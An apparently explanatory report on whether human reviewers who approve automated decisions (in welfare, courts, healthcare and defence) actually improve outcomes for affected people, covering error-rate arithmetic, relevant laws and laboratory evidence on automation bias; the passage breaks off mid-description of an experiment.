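# Does keeping a human in the loop change outcomes for the people affected?

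## What a human in the loop is and how its effect can be judged

A human in the loop is a person who must approve each decision of an automated system before it takes effect. Welfare offices, courts, hospitals and armed forces use this arrangement, and a growing number of laws require or encourage it. Lawmakers mostly expect the person to protect those affected by catching the machine's mistakes in time. Whether this happens has to be tested, and the answer depends a good deal on how the question is asked.

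Suppose a tenant applies for housing benefit. A computer system compares the application with tax and bank records and recommends refusal because it calculates that the tenant's income is above the limit. An official reads the recommendation and the tenant's file, and must approve or change the recommendation before a letter goes out. The official is the *reviewer*. The tenant is the *affected person*, meaning the person the decision is about. The term doesn't include the official who operates the system or the agency that owns it.

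Suppose the office handles 1,000 applications and the system gets 100 of them wrong. Reviewers correct 30 of the 100 wrong recommendations, a *catch rate* of 30%. They also turn 45 of the 900 right recommendations into wrong decisions, a *false reversal rate* of 5%. The *override rate* counts every change, good or bad, so it is 75 in 1,000, or 7.5%. It doesn't show whether the changes reduced errors overall. In this example, 115 applicants receive a wrong decision (the 70 errors the reviewers missed plus the 45 they added), compared with 100 if the system had decided alone. Reviewers may miss errors partly because of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation even when other available information contradicts it, which psychologists have studied in experiments since the 1990s.

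The office could instead use a *human on the loop*. The system would send out its own letters while an official watched and could stop or reverse a decision. It could also rely on reviews of the system's overall performance. Staff would examine many finished decisions together, rather than checking the tenant's case as it was processed, and would repair or withdraw the system if they found a high error rate or a group that fared badly. An appeal also differs, because the reviewer first sees the decision after it has taken effect.

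Definitions of a human in the loop vary. In *Humans in the Loop*, a law review article on American and European law's treatment of such people, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) define one as an individual involved in a single, particular decision made with an algorithm. They deliberately do not require the person to be effective, because the law so often puts people into the loop without making sure that they can do anything useful there. Their definition also includes many people whom this report would describe as on the loop.

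### Steps and results

An inspector could judge the housing office by a *process standard*, checking whether it carried out the required steps, such as having an official with the right training approve each decision and keeping a record. The inspector could also use an *outcome standard*, comparing what happened to the tenants with what would have happened without the official. The hypothetical office meets the process standard but fails the outcome standard if the inspector simply counts errors.

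The process standard is far easier to apply, because a log of approvals usually exists already. To apply an outcome standard, somebody has to establish which decisions were right and estimate what would have happened under an arrangement the office did not use. They also have to weigh the results because, as Crootof and colleagues note, false positives and false negatives often differ in seriousness, and a system that catches more true cases will typically raise more false alarms. If all 30 corrections in the example reversed refusals of eligible tenants, and all 45 false reversals gave money to people above the income limit, then tenants gained from a step that made the office less accurate, though an agency may later demand overpaid money back.

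### Compared with what

"Without the official" can mean several things, and the same approval step can look good in one comparison and bad in another. A government considering dropping the step needs to compare person plus machine with machine alone. In the example, the person and machine together make 115 errors and the machine alone makes 100. An office deciding whether to buy its first machine needs to compare person plus machine with person alone. If officials working unaided would get 180 applications wrong, the purchase looks like a good one. A legislator choosing among protections has a harder comparison to make, between the approval step and a different safeguard. For instance, the system might pass to officials only those applications in which the income records conflict with the declared income, so that they could spend an hour on each. If that left 60 errors, the approval step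 would be a poor use of the officials' time.

People often use research that answers one of these questions to argue about another. A trial in which doctors diagnose better with an AI system than without it measures how much the system helps the doctor. It doesn't measure whether the doctor's approval adds any protection for patients, because no group in such a trial received the machine's answer alone. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) reports from the experimental literature that algorithmic advice can make people's predictions more accurate, but that people are typically wrong about when to depart from the advice. Quoted separately, these findings seem to support opposite policies, because the first favours a person with a machine over a person alone, and the second suggests that the machine alone would often have done better still.

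Some evidence fits none of the comparisons. Green also reports that London police who checked matches from a live facial recognition system judged them correct three times as often as they really were. This is good evidence that the officers trusted the system too much, but it does not show how many wrongful stops they still prevented, and therefore whether passers-by were better off with the check than without it.

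### The roles of a reviewer

Accuracy is only one reason to keep a human in the loop. Crootof and colleagues argue that nobody can assess whether a human improves a system without knowing what the human is meant to do, and that policymakers rarely specify this. They distinguish nine roles, and one person can fill several at once. Outcome figures are much better for judging some of these roles than others.

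| Role | What the reviewer is there to do | What outcome figures can capture |
|---|---|---|
| Correction | Fix factual errors, adapt a general rule to an unusual case, counter a bias | Most of it, through catch rates, false reversal rates and errors by group, provided people agree on what a right decision is |
| Resilience | Take over or stop the system when it breaks down | The harm avoided, but breakdowns are rare and figures from ordinary days reveal little |
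| Justification | Give reasons that make a decision more legitimate | Some effects, such as successful challenges, but not whether the reasons were honest or satisfying |
| Dignity | Treat the affected person as a person and not as a data record | Very little in error counts; surveys and interviews come closer |
| Accountability | Carry legal or moral responsibility | Compensation paid, but not whether the blame fell on the right person |
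| Stand-in | Show that somebody has done something about the risks | Nothing, since presence alone fulfils the role |
| Friction | Slow the system, or its adoption | The number and speed of decisions, the harm avoided and the cost of delay |
| "Warm body" | Keep a human job | Effects on workers, who are not the affected people |
| Interface | Enter information and explain results for users | Completed applications and mistakes in the data |

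The powers a human in the loop needs depend on their role. A reviewer who corrects errors must be able to change the result. One who justifies decisions needs to understand how the system reached them, but need not be able to change them. A "liability sponge", M.C. Elish and Tim Hwang's term for someone who takes the blame after an accident, perhaps only needs to be present. A reviewer may have to correct a result even when the software has not malfunctioned. Crootof and colleagues give the example of software that estimates the risk of a treatment on the assumption that blood transfusions are available. The estimate is wrong for a Jehovah's Witness who refuses transfusions, and a physician who knows the patient can adjust for it.

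Process and outcome differ most when the human's role is to protect dignity. The strong version of the dignity argument holds that a decision about someone's life is more humane just because a human took part in it, so no error rate could refute the case for having a reviewer. The weaker version, which Crootof and colleagues find more palatable, holds that the reviewer respects the tenant by doing something, such as listening to circumstances the form didn't cover or giving the tenant a chance to contest the refusal. Evidence about what reviewers do matters a great deal to this weaker version.

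AlgoSoc's *Designing a ‘fair’ human-in-the-loop* (2025), an account of a workshop by two doctoral researchers in the Netherlands, counts accuracy, resilience, dignity and friction as the roles that prevent unfair harm, and treats the others as legal or purely performative. Excluding justification seems too strict, since a tenant who learns the reason for a refusal is better placed to overturn it. The workshop's participants also worked through one case from healthcare and one from welfare, and concluded that in both the developers had built the system on the biased intuitions of the people who were supposed to check it, which makes it difficult to rely on those people to correct bias.

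The stated reason for keeping a human in the loop can also hide another one. Professionals who want to keep their jobs have a reason to argue that they catch errors. Crootof and colleagues warn that this narrows the choice of remedies, because the best remedy for a poor system may be a better system rather than a human reviewer. They accept that a regulator may want a human in the loop even if performance is somewhat worse. But when the stated purpose is to protect people from wrong decisions, it is fair to judge reviewers by their effect on wrong decisions.

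### What the main rules require

The most widely copied rule is Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). As adopted in 2016, it gives people the right, with several exceptions, not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Regulators have resisted the literal reading, under which any human involvement would exempt a decision from the rule. A working party of European data protection authorities wrote in 2018 that the involvement must be more than a token gesture, and the UK Information Commissioner's Office took the same view of rubber-stamping in 2020.

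Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design "high-risk" systems so that people can oversee them effectively, to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. According to AlgoSoc's summary of the Act, organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Article 14 does not require a person to approve every decision, so a human on the loop may be enough. These duties do not apply yet, because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law of July 2026, postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include decisions on public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already under EU safety law, such as medical devices. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 for older high-risk systems whose design they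 do not significantly change.

The EU's Digital Services Act allows online platforms to remove posts fully automatically but requires human involvement if the user complains. Under Article 20, platforms must let users complain about removals and account suspensions, and must decide the complaints under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff, not solely by automated means.

The main U.S. military text on autonomy in weapon systems, the Department of Defense's directive *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), supplies the current wording of the debate. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This is looser than requiring a human in the loop, because nobody has to approve each strike. Michael Horowitz, the official who presented the 2023 text, told reporters that it prohibits no particular weapon system, according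 to Breaking Defense. On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and remove what it called unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment, as the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego reported. In a letter to the defence secretary, Gallego (2026) objected to any revision that would shorten testing or limit operators' judgment. In the same month, a Senate committee approved a draft defence bill that would instead write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

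These provisions differ in strictness, but none requires anyone to show that affected people fare better with the reviewer than without. The AI Act comes closest because it states its purpose in terms of harm, but it only requires that effective oversight be possible.

### The assumptions behind the rules

To examine how far such policies rest on evidence, Green surveyed 41 documents: 23 laws or bills, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten documents about two disputed uses of risk scores in the United States, one in criminal justice and the other in the child welfare service of Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Twenty of the 41 restrict solely automated decisions, as Article 22 does. Fourteen emphasize that officials keep their discretion. The Wisconsin Supreme Court, for instance, allowed risk scores in sentencing as long as judges decide for themselves how to interpret them. The remaining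 seven call for "meaningful" human input. None defines the word precisely, but together they suggest a reviewer who can disagree with the system, understands how it works, and weighs all the relevant information without depending on the system's recommendation.

Green's first objection is that people cannot reliably provide the oversight these policies require. Restricting solely automated decisions changes little where an official already signs off, as is typical in high-stakes public decisions, and elsewhere a nominal signature is enough to comply. American judges do have real discretion, but they often use it to detain defendants who would have been released based on their scores. Green's second objection is that if the safeguard therefore fails, it causes harm of its own, because an agency can adopt a faulty tool, cite the reviewer as the protection, and leave the reviewer with the blame.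 Green would prefer that agencies publicly justify the tool itself before adopting it.

The counts cover only the documents Green found by searching recent legislation, scholarship and news, not all of the world's law. The first objection also has exceptions. Green cites one, an evaluation in Allegheny County which found that staff were able to override many of the algorithm's errors.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, raised similar doubts in September 2025. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) defines oversight as "effective" only if it has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes, and then questions twelve common assumptions.

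- Two concern the technology: that a system will operate only in the conditions its designers foresaw, and that it will hand over to a person when a case is out of the ordinary.
- Seven concern people and machines together: that automation leaves human judgment unaffected, that a decision is not automated if a person supervises it, that reviewers have the authority to decide, that the combination works better than its parts, that reviewers have adequate means to override, that explanations improve oversight, and that oversight can make up for a system's defects.
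- Three concern the reviewers: that they know what to do, are able to do it, and have intentions that fit the task.

The EDPS illustrates each assumption with a case or an experiment. When the English exams regulator used an algorithm to set grades in 2020, about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted, and the external advisory group had no power to change the algorithm. In Arizona in 2018, the safety driver of an Uber self-driving car was watching television on her phone when the car killed a pedestrian. In Durham, England, police officers made the final decisions when using a tool that scored suspects' risk of reoffending, but they frequently followed its recommendation.

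These cases show that each assumption can fail, but not how often. The Durham case is weaker evidence than it looks, because officers would also agree often with a tool that was usually right, and only a catch rate could distinguish that from a failure to catch its errors. It is also the only one of the three with a human in the loop. The Uber driver was on the loop and the exam advisers were reviewing a whole system, so their failures bear less directly on how an approval step affects a tenant waiting for a letter.

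## Theory of when a reviewer can change the result

An approval step changes outcomes only when the reviewer reverses a decision. Its effect on people therefore depends on how many reversals correct a mistake, how many create one, and how much each kind matters.

### The break-even condition

Suppose a system decides which benefit payments to stop, and a reviewer must approve each stop. Let *e* be the share of the system's decisions that are wrong, *c* the catch rate and *f* the false reversal rate. Out of all decisions, reviewers then correct a share *c* × *e* and spoil a share *f* × (1 − *e*). A wrongful stop takes money from someone who is entitled to it, while a false reversal pays someone who is not. Let *w* be the weight of the wrongful harm relative to the wrongful benefit. Compared with the machine alone, review helps when

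*w* × *c* × *e* > *f* × (1 − *e*)

Suppose the system makes 10,000 decisions to stop a benefit and 500 of them are wrong. Reviewers catch 30% of these and restore 150 people's payments. They also wrongly reverse 2% of the 9,500 correct decisions, which causes 190 wrongful payments. Review therefore raises total errors from 500 to 540. It is still worthwhile if a wrongful stop is more than about 1.27 times (190/150) as bad as a wrongful payment, and most people who have lost their rent money would consider it worse than that.

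The agency then buys a better system that gets only 100 of the 10,000 decisions wrong. The same reviewers, with the same two rates, now restore 30 people and make 198 false reversals.

| | First system | Better system |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions without review | 500 | 100 |
| Wrongful stops corrected | 150 | 30 |
| False reversals | 190 | 198 |
| Total errors with review | 540 | 268 |
| Override rate | 3.4% | 2.3% |
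| Share of overrides that are right | 44% | 13% |
| Break-even weight | 1.27 | 6.6 |

The reviewers are as good at their job as before, but they have fewer wrong decisions to find and slightly more right ones to overturn by mistake, so the case for reviewing every decision is weaker. The agency would still be right to buy the better system, which leaves 70 wrongful stops after review instead of 350.

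The condition also depends on which way the decisions go. If the system grants benefits and the reviewer can refuse them, false reversals harm claimants and should therefore carry more weight. An agency that makes both kinds of decision has to do the calculation separately for each.

Reviewers also cost money. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives a rule for deciding which cases justify that cost. A case is worth reviewing only if the chance that the machine is wrong exceeds the chance that an error remains after review plus the cost of a review divided by the loss from an error. If 3% of reviewed cases are still wrong and a review costs 2% of that loss, only cases with more than a 5% chance of error are worth reviewing. The rule therefore favours sending only doubtful cases to a person. It treats the error rate after review as fixed,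 which fits an official who works through the case afresh better than one who glances at a recommendation.

### Why override rates settle nothing

The override rate is *c* × *e* + *f* × (1 − *e*), the sum of the two quantities that the break-even condition compares, so it doesn't show whether review reduces errors. Reviewers of the first system make 340 overrides, a rate of 3.4%. Total errors would fall to 240 if 300 of these were corrections and 40 were false reversals, but would rise to 840 if all 340 were false reversals.

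Regulators nevertheless treat frequent agreement as a warning sign. Green notes that official guidance in Europe and the UK treats decisions as solely automated if people agree with the algorithm too often. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI models that build and test software, proposes comparing the override rate with the machine's measured error rate. It argues that an operator who never overrides a fallible machine is not reviewing. This test exposes a reviewer who approves everything, but a reviewer who reversed decisions at random could pass it.

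The share of overrides that are right is more useful, because an agency can estimate it without knowing the machine's error rate. The break-even condition holds exactly when this share exceeds 1/(1 + *w*), which is one half if both mistakes count equally. An agency can therefore check whether its reviewers improve on the machine by having experts re-examine a sample of overrides. To learn how many wrongful stops the reviewers missed, it also needs a sample of the decisions the reviewers approved.

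### What moves the two rates

Signal detection theory describes how people tell a faint signal from noise. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people looking for inaccurate or unfair outputs. Each file gives the reviewer a stronger or weaker impression that the decision is wrong. Wrong decisions give a stronger impression on average, but some correct decisions give a stronger impression than some wrong ones. The reviewer reverses a decision when the impression passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold increases both the share of wrong decisions reversed and the share of correct decisions reversed, and raising it reduces both.

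The standard version assumes two bell curves of equal width. A 30% catch rate and a 2% false reversal rate then put the curves about 1.5 standard deviations apart. Equally skilled reviewers with a stricter threshold might catch about 15% of wrong decisions and wrongly reverse only 0.5% of right ones. In the first system, they would correct 74 wrongful stops and make 48 false reversals, reducing total errors to 474. With a looser threshold, they might catch 60%, reinstating about 300 people but also causing 950 undue payments. Telling reviewers to be more critical only shifts the threshold, whereas moving the curves further apart requires better information, more skill or more time.

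The best threshold also depends on how rare errors are. If reversing a right decision is as bad as leaving a wrong one in place, a reviewer of the first system should reverse a decision only when the evidence is at least 19 times likelier to appear in a wrong decision than in a right one. For the better system, the figure is 99. Reviewers who catch a smaller share of errors after an upgrade may therefore be using good judgment rather than being careless. But rarity can also affect reviewers in a less rational way. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output where losses can be high, points to evidence that human inspectors disproportionately miss rare targets, so checking a very accurate system can cost more than checking a poor one.

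A reviewer's chance of catching an error also depends on how long they spend checking. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, treats checking as a search in which the chance of finding an error within *V* minutes is 1 − exp(−*V*/κ), where κ is the average time needed to find an error that is there. In Lijo's example κ is five minutes, so two minutes of checking finds 33% of errors and ten minutes finds 86%. At that value, reviewers would catch 30% of errors by spending slightly under two minutes on each file.

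Lijo also calculates the machine error rate below which checking is no longer worthwhile. It is about 0.85% if a missed error causes 600 minutes of later work and a found one takes ten minutes to repair. Above this cut-off, a worker who knows the true error rate and checks for the ideal time always lets through errors at a rate of 0.85%, so a better machine saves time but doesn't reduce the errors that get through. A worker who thinks the machine is ten times more reliable than it is finishes sooner but, if the machine is poor enough, lets through ten times as many errors. An office would need 352 checked cases with no errors to be 95% confident that a machine's error rate was below the cut-off and its work could be left unchecked.

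Lijo assumes that checking never turns a right decision into a wrong one, and that the reviewer takes into account all the harm a missed error causes. Both assumptions favor review. In a benefits office, most of that harm falls on the claimant, so a reviewer who considers only the office's workload will stop checking too early.

More time helps little when the reviewer sees only the machine's data. If the system stopped a payment because of a wage record for someone else with the same name, and the reviewer sees the same record, the decision will look right however long the reviewer studies it. Suppose 300 of the 500 wrongful stops are of this kind. Reviewers can then catch at most 40% of the wrongful stops, and if they spot three quarters of the visible errors, their overall catch rate is 30%. Adding a second, equally good reviewer would raise the catch rate to 51% if the two missed errors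 independently, but to only 37.5% if both worked from the same file. Calling the claimant could help more than adding a second reviewer, because a call can bring in information the system never had.

Any of these rates can change over time. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that extended use of AI degrades the skills that oversight requires. If they are right, a catch rate measured when a system is introduced will overstate how well review protects people later.

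### The reviewer's incentives

A reviewer may also suspect an error and not correct it. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, model a decision-maker for whom a mistake is worse if it went against the machine's recommendation. The mistake may lead to an audit or a malpractice suit, or the loss may simply hurt more because following the recommendation would have avoided it. Suppose the machine recommends stopping a payment, and a wrongful stop and an undue payment are equally bad. A reviewer with no personal stake would restore the payment whenever the claimant was more likely than not to be entitled to it. If an undue payment made against the machine's advice is three times as bad for the reviewer as a wrongful stop, the reviewer will restore the payment only when at least 75% sure, and claimants considered 60% or 70% likely to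 be entitled will lose their money.

McLaughlin and Spiess prove that a penalty for going against a recommendation makes people follow recommendations more often, never improves the results and can make advice worse than no advice at all. They also observe that the penalty is often uneven. A judge who releases a defendant against advice may face an outcry if the defendant reoffends, but a judge who jails a harmless defendant faces little scrutiny, because nobody sees how the defendant would have behaved if released. They suggest that the system give the recommendation that distorts decisions less often, or withhold advice when its prediction is uncertain.

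The proof assumes that decision-makers interpret their own information correctly. If people mostly override algorithms for bad reasons, as Green concludes from the experimental literature, then pressure to comply leads them to reverse fewer correct decisions as well as fewer wrong ones, and total errors may fall.

Reviewers also choose how hard to look. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) models an employee who works to find the best option while an AI finds it independently with some probability. The better the AI, the less the employee's effort matters and the less effort the employee makes. Giving the employee the final say restores some of that effort, unless the employee is content with whatever the AI would choose. In the simplest version, where employee and organisation want the same thing, an AI that finds the best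 option half the time lowers the organisation's payoff by a quarter compared with having no AI, whoever has the final say. This version is extreme, because an employee without AI always finds the best option, but it shows how an organisation might sensibly prefer a less reliable system. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua found a similar pattern among recruiters.

Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who found that the pay needed to keep people vigilant rises sharply as the AI's errors become rare. For example, suppose a reviewer would need £2 per case to make careful reading worth the effort, and careful reading raises the chance of catching an error from 30% to 80%. If 5% of the machine's decisions are wrong, careful reading raises the chance of a correct final decision by only 2.5 percentage points,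 so a bonus for each correct decision would have to be £80. At an error rate of 1%, the bonus would have to be £400, and the reviewer would earn it on nearly every case, with or without careful reading.

### Conditions for effective oversight

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) define effective oversight in a way that covers many of these obstacles. They hold that the main purpose of oversight is to reduce risk, and that a person is effective if and only if four conditions are met.

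- Causal power: the person can really change the system or its effects. A stop button that doesn't work gives only the appearance of control.
- Epistemic access: the person knows enough about the situation to recognise a risk and to know which action would reduce it.
- Self-control: the person can decide on an action and carry it out, which exhaustion or a very dull task may prevent.
- Fitting intentions: the person wants to reduce the risk and has no conflicting aim, as a hiring manager might when told both to pick the best candidates and to correct unfairness.

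On their account, the first three conditions also make a person morally responsible for the result. Participants in the drone experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026) seem to have sensed this connection, since those without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to the crash. Sterz and colleagues also list circumstances that help or hinder a reviewer. Time pressure can undermine both knowledge and power. Reviewers who see the machine's answer first pay more attention to evidence that agrees with it. Having to file a report after each override is the kind of personal burden that McLaughlin and Spiess describe, and it may discourage reviewers from overriding at all.

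The definition is good for diagnosing failures, but Sterz and colleagues, who accept that effectiveness comes in degrees, leave open how much is enough. The reviewers in the worked example could have all four qualities to a reasonable degree and still add more errors than they remove.

Later work comes closer to measurement. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) judge oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. They distinguish three increasingly demanding achievements: taking over when the system fails, detecting its errors, and relying on it only when it is right. Only the last takes full account of false reversals. They also want several layers of oversight, with some people checking single outputs, others watching for patterns across many cases, and compliance officers enforcing the rules. Those watching for patterns could notice that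 wrongful stops cluster among people with common surnames, which a reviewer with one file cannot see.

Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* that the design of the job also affects whether a reviewer can change the result. They gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer, which they found ineffective and frustrating. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that the causes of automation bias lie partly with a system's developer and partly with the organisation that uses it, so neither can remove the bias alone.

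It is difficult to establish whether a particular workplace meets these conditions. In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum describe a choice between simple checklists that may not work and empirical tests that take a lot of resources. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends a practical test, which is to plant known errors among the cases and count how many the reviewers find. This measures the catch rate directly, and including cases known to be right would also give the false reversal rate. Planting errors also helps by making errors less rare.

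### How the promise of review can lead to a worse system

An agency that expects reviewers to catch errors may also choose a different system. Suppose it can buy one that makes 300 wrongful stops in 10,000 decisions, or a cheaper one that makes 500. It buys the cheaper one because it assumes reviewers will catch 80% of the errors, leaving only 100 wrongful stops. If the reviewers actually catch 30%, 350 wrongful stops remain, which is more than the better system would have caused with no reviewers. The reviewers still reduce the cheaper system's errors, but claimants are worse off because the agency counted on review when it chose that system.

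Green applies this argument to real policy. He thinks officials who distrust an algorithm so much that they want people to override it often should improve it or stop using it. His main example is a 2016 Wisconsin ruling on the use of COMPAS, a risk-scoring tool, in sentencing. The court worried about errors and bias, but it relied on judges' discretion and otherwise required only a list of warnings. It upheld the sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this circular, since a score that isn't allowed to change any sentence is useless, and one that does change sentences needs to be good enough to do so.

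In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) object to the phrase "human in the loop" for a similar reason. They argue that it reassures people about a system without evidence of what the human achieves.

Review can also make it easier to expand a system. *Flow-by-Flow* gives the example of an agency that halves its error rate through better screening while the number of applications triples, so the number of harmful approvals rises by half.

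It is uncertain how often agencies choose worse systems for this reason. In Green's cases, officials defended doubtful tools by pointing to human discretion, but the cases don't show what they would have done without that defence. Some might have rejected the tool, and others might have used it without any review. Requiring agencies to pay for reviewers can also have the opposite effect, by making a poor system too expensive to adopt.

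### When a person and a machine can outperform both

Reviewers can be worth having even if they only reduce the most serious errors. A more ambitious goal is what researchers call complementarity, where the person and the machine together make fewer errors than either would alone. In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) prove that combining the two parties' stated confidence alone cannot guarantee this, even when both are calibrated, meaning that events they consider 60% likely happen 60% of the time. Any fixed rule for combining their probabilities will, in some situations, do worse than the less accurate party, unless the rule essentially always follows the same party.

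Knowing how often an official and a machine are each right overall is not enough to know which of them is right when they disagree. Suppose they each judge whether 120 claimants are ineligible, always giving a probability of either 60% or 10%. They disagree in 20 cases, each giving the higher figure in ten, and all 20 claimants are ineligible. In ten cases both say 60%, and two of those claimants are ineligible. In the other 90 both say 10%, and none is ineligible. Both parties are perfectly calibrated, and each alone would judge 102 cases correctly. Following whichever is more confident would get only 92 right, because 10% is a more confident judgement than 60%, so the rule gets all 20 disagreements wrong.

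This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show that combinations usually fail. Peng and colleagues identify two ways to avoid the problem. The parties' errors can be independent, which is hard to ensure when both use the same records, or data can be used to learn who tends to be right in which cases. Their theorem also doesn't rule out gains from a reviewer who overrides only obvious errors. If the reviewer is certain and correct in those cases, the false reversal rate is zero and every error caught is a gain, whatever the weight *w*. This guarantee doesn't apply if the reviewer is very confident but not certain.

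Sterz and colleagues describe another way to divide the work, in which the system offers a set of possible answers with a known probability that the right one is among them. If there is only one answer in the set, the system acts alone. Otherwise, a person chooses from the set. For some tasks, this has produced more accurate decisions than letting the person choose from all possible answers.

McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, design algorithms around how people respond to advice. In an online experiment, participants made 25 simulated hiring decisions with help from one of several randomly assigned algorithms. The best algorithm was built on the assumption that advice changes people's decisions only when they are uncertain. People who used it did better than both unaided people and any of the algorithms alone. To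 design advice this way, an agency needs to know where its officials go wrong unaided, which is easiest to learn before it automates their work.

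## Laboratory experiments on reviewers and machine advice

In an experiment, the researcher knows which recommendations are wrong and can show the machine's advice to some participants but not others. The researcher can then measure how often people improve on the machine's recommendations and how often they make them worse, which an agency can rarely do with its own decisions. In most of the experiments described here, participants saw a recommendation and then made the final decision, so they were humans in the loop.

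### Person and machine against the better of the two

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment reported how well people and the AI each did alone and how well they did together. Because the tasks used different units, Vaccaro and colleagues expressed each difference in performance in standard deviations. By convention, a difference of about 0.2 is small and about 0.5 is medium.

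People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). When people outperformed the AI, the combination did better than people alone by 0.46, but it fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was the stronger of the two. This last figure is the relevant one for an agency whose system is already more accurate than its staff, because it means that reviewers typically made such systems' results worse.

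One team in the pool used the same interface and source of participants for several tasks, so its results are easy to compare. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. When identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves, which would mean that reviewers add least where the AI is strongest.

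The kind of task mattered too. In decision tasks, participants chose from a fixed set of options, as an official does when approving or refusing a benefit. In these tasks, the combination did worse than the better of the two by 0.27. In creation tasks, such as writing text or making images, it did better by 0.19. That gain could be due to chance, since it rests on only 34 results, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant.

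These averages are a poor guide to any single workplace, because about 98% of the variation between results reflects real differences between the experiments rather than chance. The comparison is also strict, since an agency may not know in advance whether its staff or its machine will do better. In more than 95% of the systems, the person decided after receiving the AI's input, so the pool contains little evidence on other ways of dividing the work. Only three experiments assigned person and machine separate parts of the task in advance. They showed an average gain of 0.22, but the confidence interval ran from a loss of 0.42 to a gain of 0.87. The pool ends in mid-2023, and AI systems now outperform people at many more tasks, so the situation in which reviewers reduced accuracy has probably become more common.

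### Risk scores and racial disparity

An average does not show who is affected by the errors. In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) asked 554 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to predict whether defendants released before trial would be rearrested or fail to appear in court. Each participant read 25 short profiles drawn from 500 real defendants whose later behaviour was known. A randomly chosen group also saw a risk score from an algorithm similar to those used in American courts. Participants earned larger bonuses for more accurate predictions.

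Participants without the score wrongly predicted a violation for 17.7% of the defendants who complied, compared with 14.8% for participants with the score and 10.1% for the score alone. For every 1,000 compliant defendants, showing participants the score would have prevented 29 wrong predictions, and using the score alone would have prevented another 47. Participants who expressed more confidence performed worse, and participants' ratings of the algorithm's accuracy bore no relation to its actual accuracy.

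Participants also used the score differently for black and white defendants. When the score was higher than the average prediction of participants who had not seen it, it influenced predictions about black defendants 25.9% more strongly than predictions about white defendants. Participants' predictions were higher than the score for 30.0% of black defendants and 22.0% of white defendants. This second difference seems to come from double counting. Participants reacted to prior arrests and convictions, which the algorithm had already taken into account and which were more common among the black defendants. After Green and Chen controlled for such attributes, race had no significant association with departures from the score.

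The effect on defendants was smaller than these percentages suggest. When the score led participants to raise their predictions, the average increase was 7.5 percentage points for black defendants and 6.3 for white defendants, a difference that was statistically significant in only one of the two analyses. Participants who saw the score also wrongly predicted violations less often. For each group, this closed about 39% of the gap between the error rate of unaided participants and the algorithm's lower rate. The rate for black defendants was still 18.3%, twice that for white defendants, and would have been lower if participants had copied the score.

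Better predictions do not always lead to better decisions, so an evaluation that measures only predictive accuracy can miss harm to the people affected. A judge who predicts reoffending must still decide how much risk justifies detention. Green and Chen (2021), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, separated these two steps in an experiment with 2,140 lay participants, who made simulated decisions about pretrial detention or government loans for home improvement. Seeing an algorithm's risk scores made participants' predictions more accurate but also changed how they weighed risk. In the pretrial task, they reacted more strongly to increases in perceived risk, which raised the racial disparity in detention by 1.9%. In the loans task, they became more cautious at every level of risk, which reduced the aid they granted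 by 8.3%.

### Automation bias and the largest errors

In some experiments, people follow a machine's wrong advice. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) cites a study of drug prescribing in which errors rose by 56.9% when the software wrongly indicated that a drug was unsuitable for the patient. By contrast, in another experiment the paper cites, participants who had already predicted whether defendants would reoffend seldom changed their minds after seeing a computer program's estimate.

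Reviewers can also intervene often without improving the outcome. For *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) recruited 292 people in Switzerland, mostly students, to forecast how American high school students had ranked in a national maths test. Participants chose between recommendations from a statistical model and from another person. The recommendations were almost identical, and the researchers told participants that both sources were equally accurate on average. One group of 108 had to accept the recommendation unchanged, while the other 184 could adjust it.

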